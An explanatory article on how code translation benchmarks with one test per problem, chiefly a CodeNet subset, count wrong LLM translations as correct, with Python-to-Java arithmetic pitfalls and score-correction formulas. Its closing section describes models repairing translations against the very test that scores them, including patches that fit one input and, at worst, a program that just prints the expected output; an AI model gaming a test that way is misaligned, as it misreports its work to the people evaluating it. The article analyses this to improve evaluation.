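# Code translation benchmarks with one test per problem: how wrong programs are counted as correct

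## What a test can show about a translated program

Code translation means rewriting a program in another programming language so that it behaves the same. The original is the source program, and the rewritten version is the translation. Organisations translate code mainly because old software is expensive to maintain, since languages such as Fortran and COBOL have far fewer users than Python or Java (*CodeTransOcean*, Yan, Tian and colleagues, 2023). Translating by hand is also expensive. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent around $750 million and five years moving its platform from COBOL to Java, according to *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020). Organisations also translate code to make it more secure. Memory errors are a leading cause of vulnerabilities in C programs, and the US defence research agency DARPA has a programme,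 TRACTOR, to translate C automatically into Rust, which prevents most of these errors.

Most recent translation systems use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots. An LLM can produce a translation that compiles and reads well but behaves differently from the source program, so researchers evaluate LLMs on benchmarks, which are collections of source programs with tests. Some benchmarks have a dozen or more tests per program, and others have only one.

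The following Python program reads a whole number, divides it by ten and rounds down:

```python
n = int(input())
print(n // 10)
```

An LLM might translate it into Java like this:

```java
import java.util.Scanner;

public class Main {
    public static void main(String[] args) {
        int n = new Scanner(System.in).nextInt();
        System.out.println(n / 10);
    }
}
```

The Java version replaces Python's `//` with `/`, a mistake that *Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) reports in real LLM output. On the input 57, both programs print 5. On −57, the Python program prints −6 because `//` rounds down, while the Java program prints −5 because `/` on whole numbers rounds towards zero. A benchmark that runs the translation only on 57 will count it as correct.

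### How a benchmark scores a translation

A test case is one input and the output expected for it. A test suite is all the test cases a benchmark uses to check one program.

1. The LLM receives the source program and the name of the target language, and returns a translation.
2. A script compiles the translation, if the target language needs compiling. A translation that does not compile has failed.
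3. The script runs the translation on the input from each test case, either by feeding it text as if someone had typed it or by calling a function with given arguments.
4. The script compares the printed output, or the value the function returns, with the expected output.
5. The translation counts as correct if every comparison matches. A crash, a wrong output or a run that never finishes counts as a failure.

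Pan and colleagues apply this rule to 43,379 translations by seven LLMs. Two of their datasets, CodeNet and AVATAR, supply inputs with expected outputs. A third, EvalPlus, supplies unit tests, short pieces of code that call a function and check the result. Their CodeNet subset has one test per program.

Computational accuracy is the share of translations that pass all their tests. Lachaux and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020 along with TransCoder, a neural translator for C++, Java and Python. They defined a translation as correct if it gives the same output as the reference "for every input", but their unit tests checked only some inputs. Published scores can therefore count a translation as correct even if it gives the wrong output on an untested input.

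Most of the failed translations that Pan and colleagues examined could be rejected without an expected output, because 77.8% did not compile, 8.4% crashed and 0.4% never finished. A script needs an expected output only to detect the other 13.4%, which ran to the end and gave a wrong answer. These were 2023 models, most of them weak. When a model rarely makes syntax errors, most of its remaining mistakes can be exposed only by a well-chosen test input.

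### Why execution replaced text similarity

Earlier studies compared the text of programs instead of running them. They usually used BLEU, a score introduced in 2002 for translation between human languages. *CodeBLEU* (2020), which proposes a variant for code, explains that BLEU measures how many short word sequences a candidate shares with a reference translation.

The faulty Java program above would score well on similarity because it differs from a correct one in a single expression, while a correct program with different variable names and layout would score badly. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (2019) reports translations with a perfect score for meaning but BLEU scores ranging from 0.5 to 1.0. When TransCoder translated C++ to Java, 3.1% of its output matched the reference exactly, while 60.9% passed the unit tests.

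Later work has also found that text scores are weak predictors of how a program behaves. *Beyond BLEU* (Näumann, Keidel and colleagues, 2026) compared BLEU and CodeBLEU with program behaviour for an LLM that turns machine code back into a higher-level form, and found correlations from −0.13 to 0.35. Running the program is plainly a better measure, but it only checks the inputs somebody chose to run.

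### What a pass and a failure prove

In the example, −57 matters only if it is a valid input, which is one that the problem statement or the program's documented use allows. If the statement limits the input to a number between 0 and 1,000,000, the Java translation is right on every valid input. If the statement allows negative numbers, −57 is a counterexample, a valid input on which the two programs give different outputs.

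A translated program is functionally equivalent to its source if the two give the same output on every valid input. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Supervised Learning for Sequential-to-Parallel Code Translation*, write this as y(t) = x(t) for every t in D(x), where x is the source program, y is the translation and D(x) is the set of valid inputs of x.

D(x) should leave out inputs on which the C program performs an operation whose result the language standard leaves undefined, because the program then has no fixed behaviour for a translation to preserve. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, counts a difference between the C and the Rust only on inputs where the checks find no such operation. Hassnain also excludes inputs that break a condition stated in the code's name, comments or documentation.

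No general method can decide whether two programs are functionally equivalent. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953. To see why, suppose program A runs some program P on an input w, discards the result, and prints 0, while program B only prints 0. A and B behave the same exactly when P finishes on w. A method that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program finishes on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

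The theorem rules out a method that works for every pair of programs. A proof for a particular pair is still possible, and is easy for programs as simple as the one above. The theorem also does not apply when every program is sure to finish and the inputs are limited in size, because one could then try every input, though this is seldom practical. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a computer checking a billion of them a second would need more than 580 years. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) classes the general problem as coNP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known, even before considering programs that may never halt.

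Benchmarks therefore use tests. A single failure on a valid input, with the right expected output, proves that the translation is not equivalent to the original program, but a pass does not prove that it is equivalent. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) make the same point about whole test suites in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, noting that passing one shows identical behaviour only on the inputs tested. A pass is still evidence of equivalence, because many wrong programs would have failed, and the evidence is stronger the more wrong programs that particular test would have caught.

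Even a failed test doesn't prove that a translation is wrong, because the fault may lie in the test or in the script that compiles and runs the program. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (Rabbi, Saha and Yang, 2026) reports correct C translations that failed because the compile command left out the flag for the mathematics library.

### Agreeing with the source program, or meeting the problem statement

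Testers call whatever supplies a test's expected output the oracle. In translation, the source program can be the oracle. The tester runs it on an input, records what it prints, and requires the translation to print the same. If the source program solves a contest problem, the expected output can come from the problem's test data instead.

These two oracles represent different standards of correctness. A translation meets the first standard if it gives the same outputs as the source program, and the second if it does what the problem statement asks. The two standards are equivalent when the source program solves the problem on every valid input and the statement allows only one right output for each input.

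Matching the source program and being correct conflict most obviously when the source has a bug. A faithful translation reproduces the bug and is therefore wrong, while one that happens to fix the bug no longer matches the source. Hassnain found such a case in a small C library for handling text buffers, where one Rust function is right and the C is wrong. The study counts the Rust function as a defect because it uses the C as the oracle. The problem may be common in some collections, since Yan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about half of the solutions in the CodeNet dataset are incorrect. A benchmark built from such a collection has to filter out the wrong programs first, or the two standards will often conflict.

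A translation can also solve the problem without matching the source program's output when the statement accepts several answers. If the statement says "print any shortest route", for instance, the two programs may print different shortest routes. Test data can be wrong as well. Rabbi and colleagues removed four AVATAR cases from their evaluation because the tests contained logical errors.

The right standard depends on the purpose. A bank replacing its ledger software probably wants to keep the old behaviour, including its oddities, because other systems rely on it. Functional equivalence, as Ke and colleagues define it, is the first standard.

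### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept, and a false negative is a correct program that the evaluation rejects. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a false positive. The task is to decide whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. One program checks only that they add up to 17. It passes every test supplied, but it would also accept 5, 6 and 6.

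Liu and colleagues, however, use the labels the other way round. For them, a false positive is a correct program that fails a test, and a false negative is a wrong program that passes. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) likewise calls a test a false positive if it fails on software with no planted defect. Both works are about finding bugs, so a "positive" is a failed test. Work on scoring programs tends to treat acceptance as the positive result. For example, *MatchFixAgent* (2025), which is about checking translations, reports a false positive in which two validation tools passed a Rust translation that returns an error where the Go source program continues. A reader has to check what "positive" means in each paper before using its figures.

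### Two rates with the same name

"False positive rate" can mean different things even in papers that define a false positive the same way, because they divide by different totals.

The wrong-program acceptance rate measures a test suite by the share of all wrong programs that pass it. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, reports the true negative rate, which is the share of incorrect solutions that the tests reject. Subtracting that rate from 1 gives the acceptance rate.

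The share of passes that are wrong is the number of wrong programs that pass divided by the total number that pass. It depends on both the test suite and the programs being tested.

In statistics, "false positive rate" normally means the wrong-program acceptance rate, which is the number of wrong programs that pass divided by the number of all wrong programs. Some papers on code use the term for the share of passing programs that are wrong. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, report a false positive rate of 4% for their CodeContests dataset, meaning that 4% of the passing programs they read were wrong. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses the term in the same way. A fuller set of tests rejected 4 of the 216 program repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests, which gives a rate of 1.85%.

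Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and half of the wrong ones. A strong model and a weak model each produce 100 programs.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong programs | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 5 | 45 |
| All programs that pass | 95 | 55 |
| Wrong-program acceptance rate | 5 of 10 = 50% | 45 of 90 = 50% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 5 of 95 = 5.3% | 45 of 55 = 81.8% |

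For both models, 50% of the wrong programs pass the tests. But the share of passing programs that are wrong is 5.3% for the strong model and 81.8% for the weak one, whose reported score is 55% when its true score is 10%. This share therefore cannot be carried over from one model to another, even on the same benchmark.

A researcher can estimate the share of passes that are wrong by examining programs that passed, but estimating the acceptance rate requires running the tests on a set of wrong programs. The result will depend on how subtle the mistakes in those programs are.

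The share of passing programs that are wrong is more useful for correcting a published score. Taking 5.3% off the strong model's 95 passes leaves its 90 correct programs. This works only because the tests in this example never reject a correct program. If a faulty compile command made 5 of the 90 correct programs fail, 85 correct and 5 wrong programs would pass. The benchmark would then report the correct score of 90% despite misjudging ten programs.

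## How a wrong translation passes a single test: examples and arithmetic

A wrong translation often passes a single test because the two languages behave the same on ordinary inputs and differently on unusual ones. For example, Python and Java both have the remainder operator `%`, but it can give different results for negative numbers.

### A remainder with the wrong sign

This Python program reads two whole numbers and prints the remainder after dividing the first by the second:

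```python
a, b = map(int, input().split())
print(a % b)
```

A literal translation into Java keeps the operator:

```java
import java.util.Scanner;

public class Main {
    public static void main(String[] args) {
        Scanner in = new Scanner(System.in);
        int a = in.nextInt();
        int b = in.nextInt();
        System.out.println(a % b);
    }
}
```

On the input `7 3`, both programs print 1. On `-7 3`, the Python program prints 2 and the Java program prints −1. The Java program compiles and runs without warning. Rabbi and colleagues list this difference among the translation errors in their study, separate from failures caused by a faulty test setup.

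The cause is the same difference in rounding as in the earlier `//` example. In both languages, the remainder is a minus b times the quotient. For −7 ÷ 3, the quotient is −3 in Python, which leaves a remainder of −7 + 9 = 2, and −2 in Java, which leaves −7 + 6 = −1. A non-zero remainder therefore has the sign of b in Python, according to *Binary arithmetic operations* in the Python documentation, and the sign of a in Java, according to *Chapter 15. Expressions* in Oracle's Java language specification.

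| Input | Python prints | Java prints |
|---|---|---|
| `7 3` | 1 | 1 |
| `-7 3` | 2 | −1 |
| `7 -3` | −2 | 1 |
| `-7 -3` | −1 | −1 |
| `-6 3` | 0 | 0 |

The outputs differ only when the two numbers have opposite signs and the first is not a multiple of the second. A tester who includes a negative number can still miss the error by choosing `-6 3`.

If the problem statement allows only non-negative a and positive b, and both fit in a Java `int`, the Java program is correct, because `-7 3` is not a valid input. But a translation can still be wrong under such limits, since a program can compute a negative number from positive inputs. *Clarify programming faq* (Reedy, 2017) quotes an example from the Python FAQ: if a clock shows 10 now, what did it show 200 hours ago? A Python program that reads 10 and 200 and prints `(10 - 200) % 12` gives the right answer, 2. The same expression in Java gives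 −10. If the test had used 3 hours instead of 200, both programs would have printed 7.

A programmer who notices the problem can still fix it wrongly. CERT Secure Coding's *Do not assume that the remainder operator always returns a nonnegative result* describes a Java program that uses `hashKey % 16` as a position in an array and crashes if a negative key gives a negative position. The recommended fix is to remove the minus sign from the remainder. That prevents the crash, but −7 and 3 would now give 1, while Python gives 2. A translator can use Java's `Math.floorMod` instead. Its result has the sign of the second number, as LogicBig's *Java* explains, so it matches Python on every row of the table.

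### Rounding, overflow and shifts

Python's `round(2.5)` gives 2, while Java's `Math.round(2.5)` gives 3. Python rounds numbers exactly halfway between two whole numbers to the even one, according to its documentation, while Java's `Math.round` always rounds them up. Rabbi and colleagues write that C, C++ and Java typically round such numbers away from zero. This is right for 2.5, but `Math.round` turns −2.5 into −2, as Python's `round` does. The two functions also agree on 1.5 and 3.5, but disagree on 0.5 and −1.5. Even a test that deliberately uses a half can therefore miss the error of translating `round` as `Math.round`.

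Rounding to two decimal places can go wrong in another way. In Python, `round(2.675, 2)` gives 2.67, because the computer stores 2.675 as a slightly smaller number. Java programs often round to two places by multiplying by 100, rounding, and dividing by 100. For 2.675, the multiplication gives exactly 267.5, so the Java program returns 2.68.

Large numbers cause a different error. Python integers can be as large as memory allows, but a Java `int` has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If a product is too large, Java keeps only its lowest 32 bits and reports no error, as Oracle specifies. For example, 100000 * 100000 is 10,000,000,000 in Python but 1,410,065,408 in Java, which is the true product minus 2 × 2^32.

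Suppose a program squares its input n. The Java version, which uses a 32-bit `int`, is correct for every n up to 46,340. That covers every valid input if the problem statement limits n to 1,000, but if the limit is 50,000, the Java version is wrong on the top 3,660 values, or 7.3% of the valid inputs. Declaring the variable as a 64-bit `long` would fix the error.

Shifting bits to the left has a similar limit. `1 << n` equals 2 to the power n in both Python and Java for every n from 0 to 30. But Java uses only the lowest five bits of the shift distance for an `int`, so `1 << 32` gives 1 in Java and 4,294,967,296 in Python.

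### Inputs that reveal little

Even a valid input may be a weak test if most wrong programs would give the same output as a correct one. Lachaux and colleagues met this problem when building the tests for TransCoder. They collected functions that the tutorial website GeeksforGeeks publishes in C++, Java and Python, and generated ten random inputs for each function. One function, `checkDivisibility`, takes a whole number as a string of digits and returns True if the number is divisible by 13. Lachaux and colleagues warn that such a function could return False every time if the test strings contain random characters instead of digits.

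The problem is slightly less severe for this function. The code does arithmetic on the character codes without checking that the characters are digits, so it returns True by chance on about one random string in 13 and False on the rest. A translation that consists only of `return False` would pass one random test 92% of the time and all ten tests 45% of the time.

Lachaux and colleagues therefore drew some strings from letters, some from digits, and some from only 0 and 1. They also checked a script by hand if the function gave the same output on all ten inputs. The hand check matters here because random digits do not make True any more common, since only one whole number in 13 is divisible by 13. Testing one multiple of 13 and one number that is not a multiple would be better, but a benchmark with a single test cannot include both. When a function can return only True or False, any single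 test will accept one of the two programs `return True` and `return False`.

The Python version of `checkDivisibility` is wrong but passes a single test. GeeksforGeeks' *Check if a large number is divisible by 13 or not* runs each version on one number, 83959092724, which is a multiple of 13. The C++ and Java versions split the digits into groups of three from the right, moving a counter, `i`, three places to the left for each group, and alternately add and subtract the groups.

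The Python version looks like a line-by-line copy of the C++, and keeps its comments about C. It also changes `i` inside the loop, but a Python `for` loop sets `i` again at the start of each round, so the counter moves only one place per round and the groups overlap. The first example in the tutorial's description of the task is 637, which is 13 × 49. The correct calculation has a single group, 637. The Python version uses three groups, because Python also reads negative positions from the end of the string. It computes 637 − 763 + 376 = 250, which is not a multiple of 13, and returns False.

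On other numbers the Python version makes the opposite error and returns True when the number is not divisible by 13. The function adds zeros to the end of the string until the length is a multiple of three. If the new length is even, the overlapping groups multiply every digit by 91 or −91. Since 91 is 7 × 13, the total is always a multiple of 13. The Python version therefore returns True for every number with 4, 5, 6, 10, 11 or 12 digits, including 1000, which is not divisible by 13. The tutorial's test number has 11 digits, so the Python version passes only because the right answer is True. A random 11-digit number would have exposed the error 12 times out of 13.

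Lachaux and colleagues print the same Python code as an example from their test set. To validate each test script, they compared the reference function with a copy of itself, which cannot reveal a mistake in the reference. A correct Python translation of the C++ version would disagree with this reference on an input such as 1000, and the script would reject it.

### The chance of passing n tests

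Suppose a tester picks a valid input at random, and let d be the probability that a particular wrong translation gives a different output from the source program on it. The translation passes one test with probability 1 − d. It passes n independent tests with probability

(1 − d)^n

For the remainder program, suppose b is always 3 and a is equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100. The outputs differ when a is negative and not a multiple of 3. This is true of 67 of the 201 values, so d = 1/3.

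| d | Passes 1 test | Passes 10 tests | Passes 25 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 67% | 1.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 35% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 78% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a wrong translation, a tester needs 29 random tests if d is 0.1, and 299 if d is 0.01. Random tests are very unlikely to catch some errors. In Java, dividing −2,147,483,648 by −1 gives −2,147,483,648 again, because the true answer, 2,147,483,648, is one more than the largest `int`. A Java translation that divides two `int` values and rounds down, as Python does, can be wrong on only this pair out of about 18 quintillion.

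Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) use the same expression in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* to measure how similar two programs are. They take the average share of test cases on which the programs give the same output, which corresponds to 1 − d, and raise it to a power. As the power grows, the measure stays at 1 for programs that always agree and falls toward 0 for all others, so it approaches strict equivalence. They study how to choose among programs that an LLM has written from a description, but the calculation is the same for a source program and its translation.

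The formula can also show how much a pass rules out. If (1 − d)^n is below 0.05, a translation with that d would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. After one pass, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that d is below 0.95, meaning that the translation is wrong on less than 95% of valid inputs. Ten passes lower the bound to about 0.26, and 25 to about 0.11.

This bound does not account for what the tester knows about the translation system. Suppose 90% of a system's translations are correct, and every wrong one has d = 0.1. Passing one test raises the chance that a translation is correct from 90% to 90.9%, and passing 25 tests raises it to 99.2%. Most of the confidence in a translation that has passed one test therefore comes from the system's record.

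### Why real tests are not random draws

The formula assumes that every test is an independent random draw from the valid inputs, but people usually choose benchmark tests deliberately, and a chosen test can be much better or much worse than a random one. A sample input in a problem statement is meant to explain the task, so it is likely to be small and ordinary, like `7 3`, and will miss most of the errors above. Contest organisers want to reject bad programs, so they may include the largest number allowed. In the squaring example with a limit of 50,000, that test would catch the error every time, while a random test would catch it 7.3% of the time.

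Tests for the same problem also tend to resemble each other. If all 25 tests for the remainder program use positive numbers, the Java translation passes every one, although the chance of that under the formula with d = 1/3 is only 0.004%. Adding tests helps only if they cover new kinds of input.

The fraction of inputs that expose the error, d, also depends on how the tester picks the inputs. For the same translation, d is 1/3 when a ranges from −100 to 100. When a ranges from −10 to 1,000, only 7 of the 1,011 values expose the error, so d falls to 0.7%.

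Even with truly random tests, using one average value of d for a whole benchmark is a mistake. Suppose half the wrong translations have d = 0.5 and the other half have d = 0.01. One random test accepts 50% of the first half and 99% of the second, or 74.5% overall. If every wrong translation had a 74.5% chance of passing each test, 25 tests would accept only 0.06% of them. They actually accept 39%, because they catch almost all the translations with d = 0.5 but miss most of those with d = 0.01. The share of wrong programs that pass one test is therefore not enough to calculate the share that would pass 25.

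### From the reported score to the true score

A benchmark reports the share of translations that pass, S. To find the share that are truly correct, one needs both kinds of mistake:

- p is the share of translations that are truly correct.
- a is the share of correct translations that the evaluation rejects.
- b is the wrong-program acceptance rate, the share of wrong translations that pass.

Correct translations that pass make up p(1 − a) of the total, and wrong translations that pass make up (1 − p)b. Adding them gives the reported score:

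S = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Solving for p gives:

p = (S − b) / (1 − a − b)

The second formula works as long as a correct translation is more likely to pass than a wrong one, meaning a + b is less than 1.

Suppose the evaluation never rejects a correct translation (a = 0) and a system scores 96%. If half of all wrong translations pass (b = 0.5), the true score is p = (0.96 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 92%. Out of 100 translations, 92 are correct, 4 are wrong but pass, and 4 are wrong and fail. The next table gives the true score for other values of b, also with a = 0.

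| b | True score if S = 96% | True score if S = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0% |

As with the strong and weak models earlier, the lower score needs the larger correction: 20 points against 4 when b is 0.5.

The correction is also sensitive to a. If S is 96%, b is 0.5, and the evaluation rejects 3% of correct translations, p is 97.9%, which is higher than the reported score. Correcting for wrong programs that pass but not for correct ones that fail could therefore make the score less accurate.

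The corrected score is also subject to sampling error. Rabbi and colleagues used 200 CodeNet translations for each pair of languages. A score of 96% on a sample that size has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. The correction divides by 1 − a − b, so if a is 0 and b is 0.5, the margin doubles to about 5.4 points. Uncertainty about a and b widens it further.

If a and b are the same for two systems, the one with more correct translations will also have the higher expected score, even if both scores are too high. But b can differ between systems, because it depends on the kinds of mistakes they make. A program that does not compile will fail any test, while one with a subtle arithmetic error may well pass.

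Suppose system A produces 80 correct translations out of 100. Of its 20 wrong ones, 18 do not compile and 2 pass, so b, the share of wrong translations that pass, is 0.1. System B keeps revising each translation until it compiles. It produces 75 correct translations, but all 25 wrong ones run and 15 pass, so b is 0.6.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translations | 80 | 75 |
| Wrong translations that pass | 2 | 15 |
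| Reported score | 82% | 90% |

B scores eight points higher than A on the benchmark, although A has more correct translations. The same could happen when a newer model makes fewer syntax errors than an older one, because part of the improvement in its score may come from wrong programs that now run well enough to pass.

### Several attempts at one problem

Some evaluations let a system try each problem several times and count the problem as solved if any attempt passes. This gives wrong programs more chances. If a wrong translation passes with probability b, the probability that at least one of k independent wrong attempts passes is

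1 − (1 − b)^k

With b = 0.05, a single wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of ten wrong attempts passes is 40%. If b is 0.5, at least one of the ten is almost certain to pass. Suppose a system always mistranslates the same 10% of the problems in a benchmark. With b = 0.05, these problems add half a percentage point to its score when it has one attempt at each, and about four points when it has ten.

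Attempts by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that writes `%` in Java once will probably write it again. If all ten translations contain the same mistake, they will all pass or all fail the same test, so the chance that at least one passes stays at 5%. In practice, the chance is probably between 5% and 40%.

The formula does not apply if the system receives the result of each test and uses it to revise its translation. Later attempts then depend on the test, and the system may change the program until it gives the right output on that one input without fixing the underlying error. In the worst case, the program just prints the expected output, which always passes when there is only one test per problem.

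## Translation benchmarks that supply one test per problem

The main example of a one-test benchmark is a set of 1,000 programs that Pan and colleagues chose from CodeNet, IBM's 2021 collection of answers to programming problems. The set has 200 programs in each of C, C++, Go, Java and Python. A model translates every program into the other four languages, which makes 20 language pairs and 4,000 translations. Each program has one test, and each of its four translations counts as correct if it passes that test.

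### Why each program has only one test

*CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021) collected 13,916,868 submissions to 4,053 problems from AIZU and AtCoder, two websites that set programming problems and judge the answers automatically. The websites had already run the submissions on their own tests and accepted 53.6%.

Instead of those tests, CodeNet includes sample inputs and outputs copied from the problem descriptions, according to IBM Research's documentation for the dataset, *Project CodeNet*. Websites print these samples with a problem to show contestants what the input and output look like. For AIZU problems, CodeNet also records how many of the website's tests a submission passed. For example, one JavaScript answer to "List of Top 3 Hills" has the entry 4/4. This shows that AIZU ran four tests, but a researcher cannot rerun them from CodeNet.

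Puri and colleagues report sample data for 98.5% of CodeNet's submissions but only 51% of its problems. These figures can both be right if the problems without samples attracted very few submissions. Puri and colleagues do not give the number of samples per problem. Pan and colleagues report one test per program, and *Function-to-Style Guidance of LLMs for Code Translation* (2025) gives the same number when it compares CodeNet with a new benchmark.

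Samples tend to be small and ordinary, so they are a poor choice for a benchmark's only test. In the documentation, IBM Research cautions that "tests are no proof of correctness", a warning it credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.

### How many tests other benchmarks supply

| Benchmark | Contents | Tests per problem | Origin of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet subset | 1,000 programs in five languages | 1 | Samples from the problem descriptions |
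| AVATAR subset | 250 problems with Java and Python answers | About 25 | Publicly available test cases |
| EvalPlus | 164 Python functions | About 16 | Unit tests, which Pan and colleagues rewrote for Java |
| TransCoder test set | 948 problems in C++, Java and Python, 568 with tests | 10 | Randomly generated inputs |
| G-TransEval | 400 translation tasks in five languages | Number not listed | Test suites supplied with the benchmark |

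The AVATAR and EvalPlus figures are averages calculated from the totals in Pan and colleagues' study (6,255 tests for 250 AVATAR problems and 2,682 tests for 164 EvalPlus functions). The AVATAR average assumes that the Java and Python answers to a problem use the same tests. If they do not, the average is about 12.5 tests per program.

The sizes of the last two benchmarks come from Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*. They describe G-TransEval as having complete test suites for every language pair, but don't say how many tests there are. They also mark CodeNet and AVATAR as having no tests. This is probably a mistake, because the sizes they list (200 and 250 problems) match the subsets that Pan and colleagues ran with tests.

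### GPT-4's scores in 2023

Of the seven models that Pan and colleagues tested, GPT-4 did best on every dataset except Click, where every model scored 0%. Current models are far stronger, but these results are still useful for examining how the number of tests affects a score. The next table compares GPT-4 with StarCoder, a code model that came second overall, and TheBloke-Vicuna, a small general model that came last. For Commons CLI and Click, which are real software libraries, the third column gives tests per source file.

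| Dataset | Translations | Tests per problem | GPT-4 | StarCoder | TheBloke-Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet | 4,000 | 1 | 82.0% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| AVATAR | 1,996 | About 25 | 61.5% | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| EvalPlus | 164 | About 16 | 79.3% | 22.0% | 7.9% |
| Commons CLI | 22 | About 14 | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Click | 15 | About 41 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The study's summary gives GPT-4 a success rate of 47.3%, which is the plain average of the five scores in the table. The 37 files from the two libraries therefore get two fifths of the weight. If every translation counts equally, GPT-4's success rate is about 75%. CodeNet then has the most influence on the result, and about 71% of GPT-4's successful translations had only one test to pass.

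Pan and colleagues found that models failed more often on datasets with more tests per program, with a correlation between 0.64 and 0.85 depending on the model. They conclude that a more rigorous test suite is better at showing whether a translation has kept the original behaviour. They also warn that weak tests can let faulty translations count as correct, and that CodeNet may have this problem because it has one test per program. They describe the tests in the other datasets as fairly rigorous.

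### What the correlation shows

The warning is sound, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. The first problem is that tests played no part in the results for the two libraries. Pan and colleagues write that these translations were never tested because the code had syntax errors. GPT-4's 13.6% on Commons CLI represents three of 22 files, and those three were simple classes that compiled. Click has the most tests per file and the lowest score, so it strengthens the correlation, even though no translation was rejected for failing any of its 611 tests.

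For GPT-4, the correlation across the five dataset scores is about 0.66, but it drops to 0.24 without Click. Leaving out both libraries raises it to 0.85, but with only three datasets left, unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a third of the time. For TheBloke-Vicuna, the correlation across the same three datasets is 0.04.

The published range is also hard to reproduce. Pan and colleagues do not say which data points they used. The correlation for TheBloke-Vicuna calculated from the five dataset scores is about 0.3, well below the lowest published value of 0.64, so the published values probably come from some other grouping of the results.

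EvalPlus does not fit the pattern. It has about 16 times as many tests per problem as CodeNet, yet GPT-4 scored only 2.7 points lower on it than on CodeNet overall. All the EvalPlus programs are in Python, and GPT-4 scored 79.9% on CodeNet's Python programs, almost the same as its 79.3% on EvalPlus. Two of the weaker models did better on EvalPlus than on CodeNet.

The extra tests may still have lowered the EvalPlus score while its simpler input raised it. EvalPlus tests call a function directly, whereas CodeNet and AVATAR programs have to read their input as text. Mistakes in reading input made up 18.1% of all the errors that Pan and colleagues found in GPT-4's translations, and only one of those mistakes was in EvalPlus.

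Scores can differ widely for reasons other than the number of tests. On AVATAR, GPT-4 succeeded on 70.8% of translations from Java programs and 52.2% of those from Python programs, a difference of 18.6 points on essentially the same problems. That is almost as large as the 20.5-point gap between CodeNet and AVATAR, which the correlation would suggest is due to the number of tests.

CodeNet's tests would have to accept 53% of wrong translations to explain the whole gap. This assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, that AVATAR's tests catch every wrong translation, and that neither set rejects a correct one. GPT-4's true score on CodeNet would then be 61.5%, not 82.0%, so of every 100 translations, 38.5 would be wrong and 20.5 of those would pass. That acceptance rate is possible for a sample input, but the real rate could be much lower if AVATAR's problems are harder.

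Some of the study's conclusions do not depend on the correlation. If the evaluation rejected few correct translations, the 82.0% is close to an upper limit for GPT-4 on these programs. GPT-4 was also clearly better than StarCoder. StarCoder could be level with GPT-4 on CodeNet only if at least 71% of GPT-4's wrong translations passed the test. GPT-4 was far ahead on AVATAR and EvalPlus too, which have more tests.

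The same reasoning applies to the study's comparison with C2Rust, a program that converts C to Rust by fixed rules. On the CodeNet C programs, 95% of C2Rust's translations passed, compared with 61% of GPT-4's. Weak tests are unlikely to explain that 34-point gap, but they could more easily explain GPT-4's 10-point lead over CxGo, a similar tool for translating C to Go.

To measure how the number of tests affects scores, a researcher would have to score the same translations twice, once with one test and once with many. Comparing scores from different datasets cannot isolate this effect, because the programs may also differ in difficulty.

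### Repairing a translation with the test that scores it

Pan and colleagues also asked GPT-4, StarCoder, CodeGen and Llama 2 to repair their failed translations. This makes the single test a bigger problem, because the prompt could include the test. The procedure had four steps:

1. The prompt repeated the source program and the original request, and added the failed translation.
2. It described the failure, using the compiler's error log, the details of the crash or the wrong output.
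3. If the translation had run but given the wrong output, the prompt could also include the test's input and expected output.
4. The researchers checked whether the new translation succeeded. They started another round only if the last one had raised the success rate by at least 5%.

In slides for the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering, Pan and colleagues show a version of the prompt that tells the model its code "should pass the following test".

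GPT-4's success rate rose by 12.3 percentage points in the first round and 1.7 in the second. The other three models had one round each and gained between 2.0 and 3.6 points.

The paper does not mention a separate set of tests for scoring the repairs. CodeNet programs have only one test each, so unless the researchers wrote new ones, the prompt included the same test that scored the repair, with the exact input and output the program had to match.

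A model does not have to cheat for this to cause a problem. Take the earlier remainder program, which prints `a % b`, and suppose its only test has the input `-7 3`. The Java translation prints −1 instead of 2 and fails. Given the expected output, a model might make this repair:

```java
int r = a % b;
if (r < 0) r += b;
System.out.println(r);
```

The program now prints 2 and passes. It is correct whenever `b` is positive, but on `7 -3` it prints 1, while the Python program prints −2. On `-7 -3` it prints −4, although it correctly printed −1 before the repair.

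AVATAR is less exposed to this because a repair would have to pass about 24 other tests besides the one in the prompt. A later prompt could include another failed test, but a program that handles only the cases shown in the prompts would probably still fail.

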